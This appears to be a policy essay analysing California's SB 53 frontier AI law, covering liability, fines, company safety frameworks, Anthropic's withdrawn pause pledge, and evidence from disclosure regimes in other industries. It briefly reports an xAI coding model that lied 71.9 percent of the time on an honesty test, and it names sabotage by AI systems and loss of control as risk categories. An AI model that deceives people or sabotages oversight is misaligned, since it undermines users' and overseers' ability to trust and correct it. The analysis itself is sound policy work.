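Product liability makes sellers pay for injuries from defective products, sometimes without proof of carelessness. The law is unsettled on whether this applies to AI models. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), writes that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. Even if models count as products, he argues, product liability would not cover harm from a model that was stolen or that a company used only internally. He concludes that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

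Public nuisance covers unreasonable interference with rights the public shares, such as health and safety. Public officials can bring these cases, and a court can order a defendant to stop the harmful activity and pay for the harm. It's hard to predict how far judges would extend public nuisance to the release of an AI model, but California has already used general law in its suit against OpenAI.

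Existing negligence law usually gives no remedy to people who lose money but suffer no injury or property damage. Ramakrishnan imagines a customer defrauded by a carelessly built AI sales agent. He wants courts to fill this gap by requiring developers to guard against conduct that would be illegal if a person did it. California has closed a different gap with Assembly Bill 316, passed in 2025, which prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

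### The published framework as evidence

SB 53 may also make negligence easier to prove. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published before the final vote, suggested that courts could use developers' safety policies to decide what counts as reasonable care.

Suppose a company promises in its framework to have outside biologists test every new model and to hold back any model that helps a novice make a known pathogen. The company skips the tests to meet a launch date, and a user makes a pathogen that injures 30 people. In a negligence suit, the victims could cite the framework to show that the company had foreseen this kind of misuse. That would answer a common defense, since courts seldom hold a company liable for misuse it could not have foreseen. The victims could also cite the framework to show that the company skipped tests it considered practical.

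The victims could add that the company broke the law, because SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their frameworks. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts often treat the violation of a statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the statute was meant to protect people from the harm that occurred. The company would reply that legislators aimed SB 53 at disasters with more than 50 victims and left its enforcement to the attorney general. A court could accept either argument, but the victims could not make theirs if the framework were purely voluntary.

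They would still have to prove that the missing tests would have revealed the danger and that the company's response would have prevented the attack.

A developer that kept all its promises could use the framework in its defense. But by default, following the rules is only evidence of reasonable care, and a jury could decide that the framework required too little. Plaintiffs might compare it with other companies' frameworks. METR found that most frameworks include conditions for halting deployment, so a developer whose framework lacks them might have to explain why. The findings in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) would help plaintiffs, because the legislature declared the use and publication of safety frameworks "an industry best practice".

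*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that companies' voluntary commitments and federal guidance have already created an accepted standard, which includes detailed testing records and a plan to halt unacceptably risky systems. A plaintiff could plausibly argue this, but the claim goes further than the evidence supports, because not every framework has conditions for halting deployment and courts have barely begun to consider the question.

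A developer's duty of care comes from tort law, and SB 53 mostly supplies evidence about whether the developer met it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* claims that SB 53's standard for catastrophic risk turns debates about safety into "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate". The law's text does not create such a duty, although a judge might cite its finding about "due care".

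Plaintiffs might also obtain more of that evidence than the public can see, because a judge could order a developer to hand over unredacted documents during a lawsuit. Knowing this, company lawyers might advise their clients to promise as little as possible, which could make AI development less safe.

### Why liability may fail for the largest harms

The arguments against relying on liability are strong, and some of the best come from scholars who support it. Nobody yet knows what reasonable care requires of a frontier developer, including how rigorously it should test for biological misuse and how much remaining risk it may accept. Courts have few precedents, and states may differ, as they have on gun manufacturers whose products criminals misuse. The American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and scholars whose work often influences courts, has a project on the subject.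 The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* lists Ramakrishnan among the project's reporters, who lead the drafting.

Courts will be slow to clarify AI developers' liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a tort case can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and that most viable claims settle first. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, an early chatbot case, a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the claims in 2025, but by January 2026 Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle it along with four related cases. Settlements can compensate families and make companies more careful, but they don't establish what the law requires of other developers.

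A company also cannot pay more than it has. In the earlier example, releasing the model brought in $300 million and carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 trillion disaster. If the company is worth $20 billion, that is the most it can lose, so its expected liability is only $20 million even if a court is certain to rule against it. Releasing the model is still profitable. Liability works better for smaller and likelier harms. A 5 percent chance of a $10 billion disaster has an expected cost of $500 million. The company could cover the full $10 billion, so it would do better to wait than to release the model for $300 million.

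Some scholars would change the rules to address these problems. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* proposes strict liability, which would remove the need to prove carelessness, and wider use of punitive damages. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) takes nuclear power as its model. The developer alone would be liable for the worst accidents, regardless of fault, up to a fixed limit. The paper argues that this limit would make the risk easier to insure and would do little to encourage carelessness, because a company's assets already limit what it can pay.

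Insurance could make developers pay for risk before a disaster, with lower premiums for those that take precautions. This works only if insurers can estimate the risk, and van der Merwe and colleagues warn that unprecedented catastrophes may be impossible to insure. Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 required developers to buy insurance.

Liability can also discourage developers from testing their models for dangers, because plaintiffs may later use a record of an alarming result as evidence. Ramakrishnan finds this especially disturbing because society depends heavily on developers to discover the risks of their own models. SB 53 reduces the problem by requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish summaries, but they still decide how thorough the assessments are.

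Disclosure is still not sufficient. Ramakrishnan concludes that government bodies or neutral experts urgently need the power to make sure developers investigate and reduce risks beforehand. Van der Merwe and his coauthors would also choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one.

### Would a release ban have worked better?

Unlike liability, a release ban doesn't require the state to wait for a victim, trace an injury back to a model or find a company with enough money to pay damages. An injunction against the $1 trillion risk would work equally well whether the developer was worth $20 billion or $2 trillion.

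But a court would have to rely on immature tests to decide whether a risk was unreasonable, with no accident to examine. A mistake in either direction could do harm, because a model that is good at finding security flaws can help criminals break into a hospital or help the hospital fix those flaws first. Ramakrishnan makes a related argument against strict liability, which could discourage developers from offering capabilities that mostly benefit other people. A badly judged ban could have the same effect, and could also make developers reluctant to look for dangers, since a bad test result could keep a profitable model off the market.

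The bans in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act were also weak in practice because neither text required the state to approve a model or see its test results before release. SB 1047 let developers submit their compliance statement up to 30 days after release. If a developer had published the model's weights by then, a court order could not have recalled the copies. The attorney general would often have needed a tip from a whistleblower to act in time.

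SB 53 is better in this one respect, because large developers must publish a summary of their risk assessment by the time they release the model. The strongest law would have required the summary some weeks before release and given the state power to act on it. Even without such a deadline, SB 1047's ban would have given executives a legal reason to hold back a model they knew to be dangerous, and ordinary tort law is only a weak substitute. For catastrophic risks, losing the ban therefore matters more than losing the liability provisions.

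### What a violation costs

The fines also fell sharply. The table shows the maximum fine for each violation by a large developer under the main enforcement provisions. The June version of New York's law comes from AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025).

| Law or bill | First violation | Later violation | Did the state have to show harm or an imminent threat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, model with $100 million in training compute | $10 million | $30 million | Yes |
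| SB 1047, model with $1 billion in training compute | $100 million | $300 million | Yes |
| SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | No |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | $10 million | $30 million | No |
| RAISE Act, final version | $1 million | $3 million | No |

SB 1047 would have allowed fines only for harms or threats from January 2026 onward. SB 53 allows a fine when a developer skips a test it committed to in its framework, even if nobody is in danger. SB 53 is therefore harsher than SB 1047 on harmless violations, though it is much milder on harmful ones.

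A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and 0.005 percent for one that takes in $20 billion. The $100 million fine in SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have been only 0.5 percent of the larger company's revenue, so that bill too would have relied heavily on injunctions and damages to influence the richest developers.

SB 53 fines developers for failing to publish or report, for making misleading statements and for breaking their own frameworks. Critics sometimes mistake the fine for a penalty for deaths. The San Francisco Public Press, for example, divided $1 million by 50 victims and arrived at a price of $20,000 per life. But a company that followed all the rules would owe nothing under SB 53 even if its model killed 50 people, while hiding a report could lead to a $1 million fine even if nobody was hurt. Victims' families would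 have to seek compensation under tort law. The same article quotes Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, who thinks that even a low fine sends a message, because without one companies would have no reason to comply.

The total could be much larger than $1 million, because SB 53 sets the limit "per violation" without specifying how to count violations. If a developer promises weekly security checks in its framework and skips them for a year, a court could treat this as one continuing failure and impose at most $1 million. If the court counted each missed check, the maximum would be $52 million in California. Under New York's final law it would be $154 million, with $1 million for the first missed check and $3 million for each of the other 51. The developer could argue against counting each check because legislators who want repeated penalties usually write them into the law,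 as New York did with its fine of $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement. Both states also tie the amount to the severity of the violation, so a court that counted 52 violations could still impose far less than the maximum.

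## Does writing a voluntary practice into law make it binding?

The effect of SB 53's fines depends on what developers promise in their frameworks. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework, and must tell the truth about it. The company still chooses its own capability thresholds, tests and safeguards, and decides whether to release a model that crosses a threshold. Defenders of the law think it sets a minimum standard for practices that companies could otherwise drop, while critics think it gives official standing to rules that companies write for themselves.

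Under California's frontier AI transparency law, the attorney general can seek a fine from a company that publishes a framework and ignores it. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026), which measures the law against ten governance principles, therefore understates the duty to comply when it concludes that the law provides only "disclosure of intent". But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework. Five weeks of testing would breach a framework that promises six, but if the framework promises "appropriate" testing, the attorney general would have to persuade a judge that the tests fell below an undefined standard.

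### The case for a floor

Anthropic (2025) made this case when it endorsed SB 53, three weeks before Newsom signed the bill. It said the law would formalize what Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already did. It expected most of the benefit to come later, as increasingly powerful models gave companies growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs in order to compete.

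Suppose two rival companies each publish a long safety report with every model. The reports take up staff time, delay launches and give critics material. If one company stops publishing, it gains a small advantage, and the other will probably stop too, even though each might have preferred to continue as long as the other did. A law that requires both to publish removes the advantage of stopping first.

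A law can also cover companies that never published much. The legislature found that not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of compliance cases, gives the example of the French company Mistral, whose documentation for its 2023 model Mixtral 8x7B included benchmark scores but little about safety testing.

Legislators have an incentive to write voluntary practices into law because doing so produces evidence. In their November 2026 report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes so quickly that a legislature that acts early may entrench ineffective rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. Under SB 53, companies design their own risk management and disclose the reasoning behind it, so that legislators know more when they write the next rules. *Regulating the Frontier*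 (2026), from the think tank AEI, similarly calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

The evidence argument depends on someone checking what companies disclose. Singer, Bateman and colleagues say the "trust but verify" approach empowers government bodies to do this, but SB 53 gives officials little power to investigate beyond what companies choose to disclose. They themselves say California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. They are also close to the policy they assess. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the working group that first proposed the approach and has since joined Anthropic.

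Anthropic also wanted stricter minimum requirements. In its endorsement, it asked that developers disclose more detail about their tests and safeguards, and that regulators have the power to update the rules. New York's final law partly meets both requests by requiring developers to set out their frameworks "in detail" and by granting rulemaking power.

### The case that the law legitimizes self-regulation

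Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a model for federal law. The group made three main points about frameworks in its critique, which it wrote before New York dropped the release ban.

Nobody systematically checks whether companies keep their promises. Enforcement has to start from a news report, a whistleblower's tip or the attorney general's own suspicions, so the group expects the state to catch only fairly egregious violations.

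The law also sets no minimum for what a company must promise. The group exaggerates slightly when it says a company could write in effect that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it doesn't think they are important. A framework has to cover ten topics, but a company could describe a minimal approach to each and still comply.

A company that regrets a promise can drop it by publishing a new version. The law requires the company to justify the change honestly, but "our competitors don't do this" would be enough.

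The group quotes Newsom himself as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". Critics of self-regulation worry that the law will suggest enough has been done. A company can now tell its critics that it complies with the country's first frontier AI law, and legislators who believe they have dealt with the problem may turn to other issues. Companies can also cite the legislature's finding that frameworks are an industry best practice, although the state has never judged whether any of them is good enough.

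Gallagher develops the objection in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. She accepts that legislators had to work with the industry's existing approach to pass anything, but objects that companies both write the standard and judge their own performance against it. In financial reporting, by contrast, companies prepare their own accounts, but a separate nonprofit board writes the accounting standards under a federal regulator's supervision.

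Dean Ball, the critic of SB 1047, has argued that not prescribing methods is a strength, because the technology is moving too fast for policymakers to choose the best ones. Gallagher thinks he is probably right that policymakers should not write the technical standards. She favors a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, in which the government sets the outcomes it wants and licensed private bodies work out how to achieve them. She and Ball therefore disagree mainly about whether anyone independent of the developers can write detailed tests yet.

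### Two developers and one broken promise

Suppose developer A promises in its framework to give outside security experts four weeks to test every new model. Developer B promises to assess cyber risks with methods it considers appropriate and to take the results into account before release. A keeps its promise for five models, then cuts testing of the sixth to two weeks to meet a launch date. B has two employees spend an afternoon assessing each model and releases them all.

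A has broken SB 53 and faces a fine of up to $1 million. B has probably complied, even though A tested its sixth model far more thoroughly than B tested any of its models. B would risk a fine only if it misled people about its tests, for example by publicly calling them extensive.

A could have launched on the same date without breaking the law if it had adopted a new framework that promised two weeks of testing and published it within 30 days with an honest explanation. SB 53 penalizes A for not doing what it promised, so A can avoid the penalty by promising less.

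At the next yearly review, A's lawyers will have a good reason to recommend B's wording. But A also has reasons to keep the promise. Customers and job applicants may prefer a company with a stronger framework, a vague framework could count against B in a negligence case, and New York's new office may demand more detail. The example shows a legal incentive to use vague wording, but we can only tell whether companies have followed it by looking at the frameworks they have published.

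### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). On December 19, 2025, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. In the announcement, Anthropic said the law ensured that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". It also said its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and might go beyond the law or differ from it.

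Anthropic's best-known promise, made in that older policy, was to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*).

Anthropic removed this promise on February 24, 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now lists the company's plans and its recommendations for the whole industry in separate columns. For a model that could help expert teams make weapons far deadlier than COVID-19, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as its existing ones, applied to more uses. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry, under which a developer should make a strong argument that its model won't significantly raise the chance of an attack with such weapons. Making that argument would probably require security that well-resourced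 attackers could not reliably defeat. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

The company's main reason is competition. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Some of its commitments apply only if it is confident that its competitors are doing the same. It also added two disclosures, a public roadmap of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months, which it aims to submit to outside review.

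Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a second reason, which Gallagher quotes. He said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding a dangerous capability could force a ruinous slowdown. He does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result. But the problem he describes would affect any law that holds companies to strict promises and lets them decide when the promises apply. A company has more to gain from concluding that its model hasn't reached the threshold when the promise is stricter, so the need for somebody else to test the model is also greater.

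SB 53 did not prevent the change, because the pause pledge was not in the document that Anthropic had published to comply with the law. Even if the pledge had been there, the law would only have required Anthropic to publish and justify the change, which Anthropic did on the day the new policy took effect.

The abandonment was public. But Anthropic had been publishing versions of its policy since 2023, when no state required it, so SB 53 does little to explain the openness. The law's ban on misleading statements may have added one constraint, since a covered developer could not safely leave a pause pledge on its website after deciding to ignore it.

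The episode shows the difference between two kinds of competition that the floor argument tends to treat as one. SB 53 removes much of the advantage of publishing less than a rival, but it leaves intact the advantage of releasing a model sooner with weaker safeguards, which is what worried Anthropic. The new policy says its recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must make the case for their systems' safety and whether that case is adequate, but SB 53 does not assign anyone to make those decisions.

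The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered such commitments from any laboratory worthless. If that view spreads, companies will gain less from making voluntary promises, and laws built on those promises will have less to enforce.

### Have frameworks become vaguer?

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI provide a baseline from just before SB 53 took effect. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Companies earned points for making a relevant commitment, whether or not they kept it. The scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

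The frameworks were already vague. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause. Several measured their risks relative to those of competitors. Some had also weakened their commitments in earlier revisions without clear justification. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks were more useful for developing a company's own risk management than for letting outsiders hold it to account.

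By July 2026, the five American developers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had published or updated fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. For the index, seven outside experts graded evidence collected up to early June. They credited Google DeepMind with adding manipulation, misalignment and internal use to its framework, and Meta with explaining in more detail how it identifies risks. The frameworks still rarely set numerical thresholds, so readers had little idea what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards.

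The same experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. For some companies, whether to pause now depends on what competitors do. A reviewer warned that this encourages a race to the bottom, since each company can use the others' conduct to justify its own.

The frameworks therefore became more detailed about risks and procedures, but less firm about when a company would stop. The example of the two developers partly predicts this, because a promise to pause is easier to violate than a description of a threat. But this doesn't show that SB 53 caused the change. Companies began making their promises conditional before the law took effect, and Anthropic's stated reason was competition rather than legal exposure. The European Union's rules also give companies reasons to write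 more detailed frameworks.

The clearest sign of a legal effect is Anthropic's separate compliance document. Gallagher describes it as significantly thinner than the company's voluntary policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. On her reading, Anthropic kept its detailed commitments where nobody could enforce them and gave the state a vague document. Anthropic says the compliance document explains its approach to safeguards. A company might also have a legitimate reason to keep two documents, since it can try out ambitious promises in the voluntary one without risking a fine if they prove unworkable. Even so, California cannot directly enforce the voluntary policy.

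In May 2026, OpenAI also released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to match the requirements of California, New York and Illinois, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. If each developer writes one document to satisfy the law and keeps another to guide its decisions, readers will need to compare the two to learn which promises the law enforces.

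The July grades may not be impartial, because the Future of Life Institute campaigns for stronger AI regulation and one of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which sponsored SB 53. The institute also says it could not independently verify companies' claims and had to assume that their official reports were truthful, so the grades are better evidence of what companies wrote than of how they behaved.

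### What do the laggards publish now?

The table checks the nine developers in the index against METR's 2025 list of published frameworks, which was compiled before SB 53 took effect. The grades cover only the index's safety framework category.

| Developer | On METR's 2025 list? | Framework in the July 2026 index? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ |
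| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | No | No | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F |
| Mistral | No | No | F |

None of the developers without a framework had published one by mid-2026. SB 53 probably did not oblige them to, because it requires frameworks only from large frontier developers. Mistral, the dataset's example of poor reporting, had promised a framework at Seoul in 2024 and still had none. On this evidence, the law had not led any more of the leading developers to publish frameworks.

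A law could still improve the documents of companies that published reluctantly, and Meta is the best example. The reviewers praised its new threat modeling but noted that it did not disclose its thresholds, treated biological and chemical risks inadequately and gave its board no power over model releases. Meta's fuller framework is a real gain in disclosure, though the index does not show whether SB 53, European law or the company's own plans produced it.

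xAI shows why a duty to comply could matter. Gallagher reports that its August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time. The company said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. No law then required xAI to follow its framework, so the explanation needed to satisfy nobody. Under SB 53, the attorney general could ask a court whether the framework really contained that exception.

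Such a case can succeed only if the framework contains a firm limit. In July 2026 the index's reviewers found that xAI's procedures did not link a breach of its thresholds to a decision about release, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". A company with a framework like that could cross its own threshold, release the model and still comply with SB 53.

Even a limit that sounds firm can be disputed. Google promises new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released a new version of its Deep Think system that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher writes that when the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google first said the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then said it had carried out additional ones. A week after the release, Google published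 a model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on that newer model. She may be wrong, but the public could not check, and a promise to evaluate is less useful to outsiders if the company can choose when to publish the results.

### Does disclosure lead to stronger rules?

Published frameworks have given later legislators practices to draw on. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 51 percent, almost three times the median. On governance, which includes audits and who makes the final decision, it would score 75 percent, against a median of 20 percent. A legislature that wanted to raise minimum requirements could start with practices that at least one company had already committed to, which would make it hard for other companies to call those practices impossible.

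The index also found that only OpenAI disclosed when external testing took place relative to its own use of a model. The company said the testing finished after a period of broad internal use. A future rule could require external testing before internal use.

California's approval of frameworks does not appear to have reduced demand for stronger rules so far. Illinois passed a law in 2026 that adds independent audits, and Newsom's officials have recommended a stricter version of SB 53. An undated Anthropic policy proposal includes federal testing of models for catastrophic risks and licensing for the people who evaluate them. More capable models and serious incidents may explain these moves better than SB 53 does, but the moves are hard to reconcile with the fear that one weak law would satisfy everybody.

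The legitimation argument is more persuasive about what later rules will look like. CSIS finds that the state bills closest to industry practice became law while the most demanding ones failed, and every bill it compared is built around a framework that the developer writes. An audit added to such a law may check only whether the company did what it said it would do. Gallagher expects Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its compliance framework because, in her view, the company designed the document to be easy to follow. In the two-developer example, the auditor would report A's two missing weeks of testing and find no violation by B.

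## Has mandatory disclosure changed conduct in other industries?

SB 53 is too new to show much about how developers behave under it. But legislators have used similar rules in other industries for decades, and researchers have measured some of the effects. Factories, water suppliers and restaurants have had to publish information about risks to the public, and some factories have also had to write their own plans for reducing those risks.

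### Publishing and planning

SB 53 combines mandated disclosure with what Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, called management-based regulation. Mandated disclosure requires a firm to publish information, such as the law's transparency reports, in the hope that it will behave better. Management-based regulation requires a firm to plan how it will reach a public goal but lets the firm write the plan. SB 53 does this by requiring firms to write and follow a safety framework.

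A state that wants a factory to release less mercury could require a particular filter, or it could set a limit on mercury and let the factory decide how to meet it. Under management-based regulation, the factory would instead study its own processes, set its own goals and write procedures for meeting them. This approach suits risks that officials cannot easily measure or control with one standard method, such as those from frontier AI.

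The drawback is that firms, rather than the regulator, make important policy choices. Coglianese and Lazer concluded that this approach entangles government and firms far more than most regulation does, because officials must intervene at several stages of production and because it is unclear what counts as "good management". Coglianese and Nash, in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, describe a system in which firms regulate themselves while the government keeps the power to oversee whether their management is adequate. SB 53 lacks that oversight power, since California can fine a developer for ignoring its own framework but not for choosing weak safeguards.

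### Toxic chemicals

Since 1987, American factories above a certain size have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency, which publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. Reported releases fell by more than 45 percent between 1988 and 1994, and the agency presented the program as a great success.

Researchers disagree about how much of the fall in releases resulted from disclosure. Nobody had tracked these releases before 1987, so researchers could not compare emissions before and after the law. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui, 2005) studied petroleum refineries, combining their reports with census data on production and spending on pollution control. The refineries had become substantially cleaner, and not by switching to unlisted chemicals or different products.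 But their toxic air emissions closely tracked emissions of ordinary pollutants such as sulfur and nitrogen oxides, which conventional rules already limited. Toxic pollution also fell as refineries spent more on controlling those pollutants.

Bui concluded that disclosure may have contributed to the fall but that people had overstated its effect. She studied only one industry, so her results do not show how much disclosure contributed elsewhere.

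Bui also looked at who had reacted to the data. Earlier studies had found that heavy polluters' share prices fell when the data came out. Bui objected that every company's data came out on the same day, so other news could have moved all their shares together. After she corrected for this, the drop for petroleum companies was no longer statistically significant. She thought the most likely explanation for any effect was that state and local governments used the data to regulate toxic chemicals more strictly. Refineries in states with specific goals for cutting toxic releases had significantly lower emissions relative to their size.

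During the 1990s, 14 states also required factories to review their production processes and set goals and procedures for reducing toxic chemicals. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared just over 31,000 plants inside and outside those states. Plants subject to the requirements reported larger drops in the total weight of chemicals released and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* also found strong evidence that pollution-prevention programs could affect toxic releases.

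Bennear's result is the most encouraging evidence for SB 53's frameworks, because the factories set their own goals, as developers do under SB 53. However, the factories also had to report their releases in pounds every year, so outsiders could see whether emissions fell after a factory made a plan. SB 53 has no equivalent measure of risk. States that passed planning laws may also have pressured factories in other ways at the same time, which would make the laws look more effective than they were.

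### Drinking water

In 1996 Congress required community water suppliers to produce yearly reports for their customers that disclosed any violations of federal drinking-water standards. The smallest suppliers had to provide the report only on request. Those serving more than 500 people had to publish it, for example in a local newspaper, and those serving at least 10,000 had to mail it to customers.

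Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 drinking water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that the disclosure rule reduced total violations by 30 to 44 percent, and the more severe health violations by 40 to 57 percent, among the larger suppliers, which had to mail their reports to customers.

*Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022) extended the research to more than 46,000 suppliers nationwide. The study matched suppliers above and below the size thresholds by their characteristics and earlier violation records, then compared how their violations changed once reporting began in 1998. Disclosure reduced health-related violations by about 33 percent, and the effect lasted at least four years. The evidence that mailing reports or posting them online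 reduced violations further was less reliable.

Baker and colleagues think the most likely explanation for this effect is that suppliers learned from measuring and reporting their own performance, although they could not test this directly. Pressure from readers does not explain it well, because most customers cannot switch water suppliers and the effect did not vary with their income or political affiliation, as it might have if residents had demanded improvements. The researchers also could not rule out that some suppliers sampled strategically to avoid detecting violations, as earlier research had found.

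An AI developer might likewise discover a weakness while preparing a transparency report that few people read. But the leading developers were already testing their models and publishing the results before SB 53, so they may have less to learn from the law than a company that had barely tested. Water suppliers were also reporting violations of binding limits, whereas AI developers measure their models against thresholds they choose themselves.

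### Restaurant grades

In January 1998, two months after a television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a letter grade after each hygiene inspection. Most cities in the county soon required restaurants to display the grade in the window. Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* found that the grades raised inspection scores by about 5 percent. Restaurants with an A earned about 5 percent more than those with a B, whereas hygiene scores had made no difference to revenue before the grades were introduced. The paper also found that hospitalizations for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent.

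That last finding became one of the best-known pieces of evidence for disclosure, and nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grading. But the finding did not hold up well when *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) expanded the hospital data from five years to 26. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades began, and hospitalizations in Los Angeles had been falling since 1994. The original method also detected the same benefit in nearby counties that had not changed their grading policies.

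Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, stood by their finding that hospitalizations fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. They acknowledged that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the grades might also have improved restaurants in neighboring counties. That is possible, but the end of the outbreak is a simpler explanation and also fits the decline before 1998.

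Ho and colleagues did not challenge the findings on revenue and inspection scores, so the grades probably influenced where people ate, but there is little credible evidence that they reduced illness. The Los Angeles results are a reason not to judge SB 53 by whether developers' documents improve, since a better score or a fuller report does not prove that anyone is safer.

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider call mandated disclosure a "spectacular failure" (quoted by Ho and colleagues). They argue that ordinary people receive far more disclosures than they can read, understand or use. Even they once treated Los Angeles's restaurant hygiene grades as an example of effective simplification, though they later expressed doubts about the reported fall in illness.

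Their argument is a good reason not to expect ordinary users to discipline AI developers by reading safety frameworks. It is less persuasive when the readers are officials, researchers and journalists who study such documents for a living. The water studies also suggest that disclosure can change a firm's conduct even without pressure from its customers.

### The California Report's history lessons

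Bommasani and colleagues relied heavily on the histories of tobacco and fossil fuels when they recommended more transparency for California. In 1954, tobacco companies paid for public statements emphasizing uncertainty about the dangers of smoking, while research they funded privately confirmed the link to disease. They lobbied against strong warnings, and the first warning rule, in 1966, required only one line on cigarette packages. Lawsuits eventually exposed the deception and led to a 1998 settlement that cost the companies an estimated $200 to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

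A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures and melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's researchers later modeled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, according to Bommasani and colleagues, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative.

These cases show that a company can learn of a serious danger early and mislead the public about it. SB 53's whistleblower protections and its ban on misleading statements address that problem. But the cases do not show that a disclosure law would have prevented the harm, because neither industry faced a comparable law at the time. Independent studies had linked smoking to lung cancer by the 1950s, yet tobacco companies still confused the public. Bommasani and colleagues themselves concluded from the tobacco case that "transparency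 alone is insufficient".

They also cautioned that they were not accusing AI companies of having the same motives. Some AI companies have published alarming findings about their own products. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. After such a disclosure, the state's main problem is deciding what to do about the danger.

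Bommasani and colleagues gave pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts as more hopeful examples. Federal and state agencies evaluate the safety of pesticides, building codes set the maximum height of a stair, and the federal government has required seat belts in new cars since 1968. These examples support the claim that industries can prosper under safety rules, but all three depend on officials setting or enforcing substantive requirements. They therefore make a better case for safety standards than for letting companies write their own.

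### When disclosure works

Together, these studies suggest that disclosure works better when people can compare the results, when somebody can act on them, when outsiders check them, and when firms expect stronger rules if they do not improve. None of the studies directly tested what makes disclosure succeed.

Los Angeles diners could compare restaurants by their hygiene grades, and water suppliers reported violations of common federal standards. SB 53 gives readers no common measure for comparing AI developers. If two developers each say their model is below their own threshold for biological risk, readers can't tell whether one model is safer or its developer set a higher threshold.

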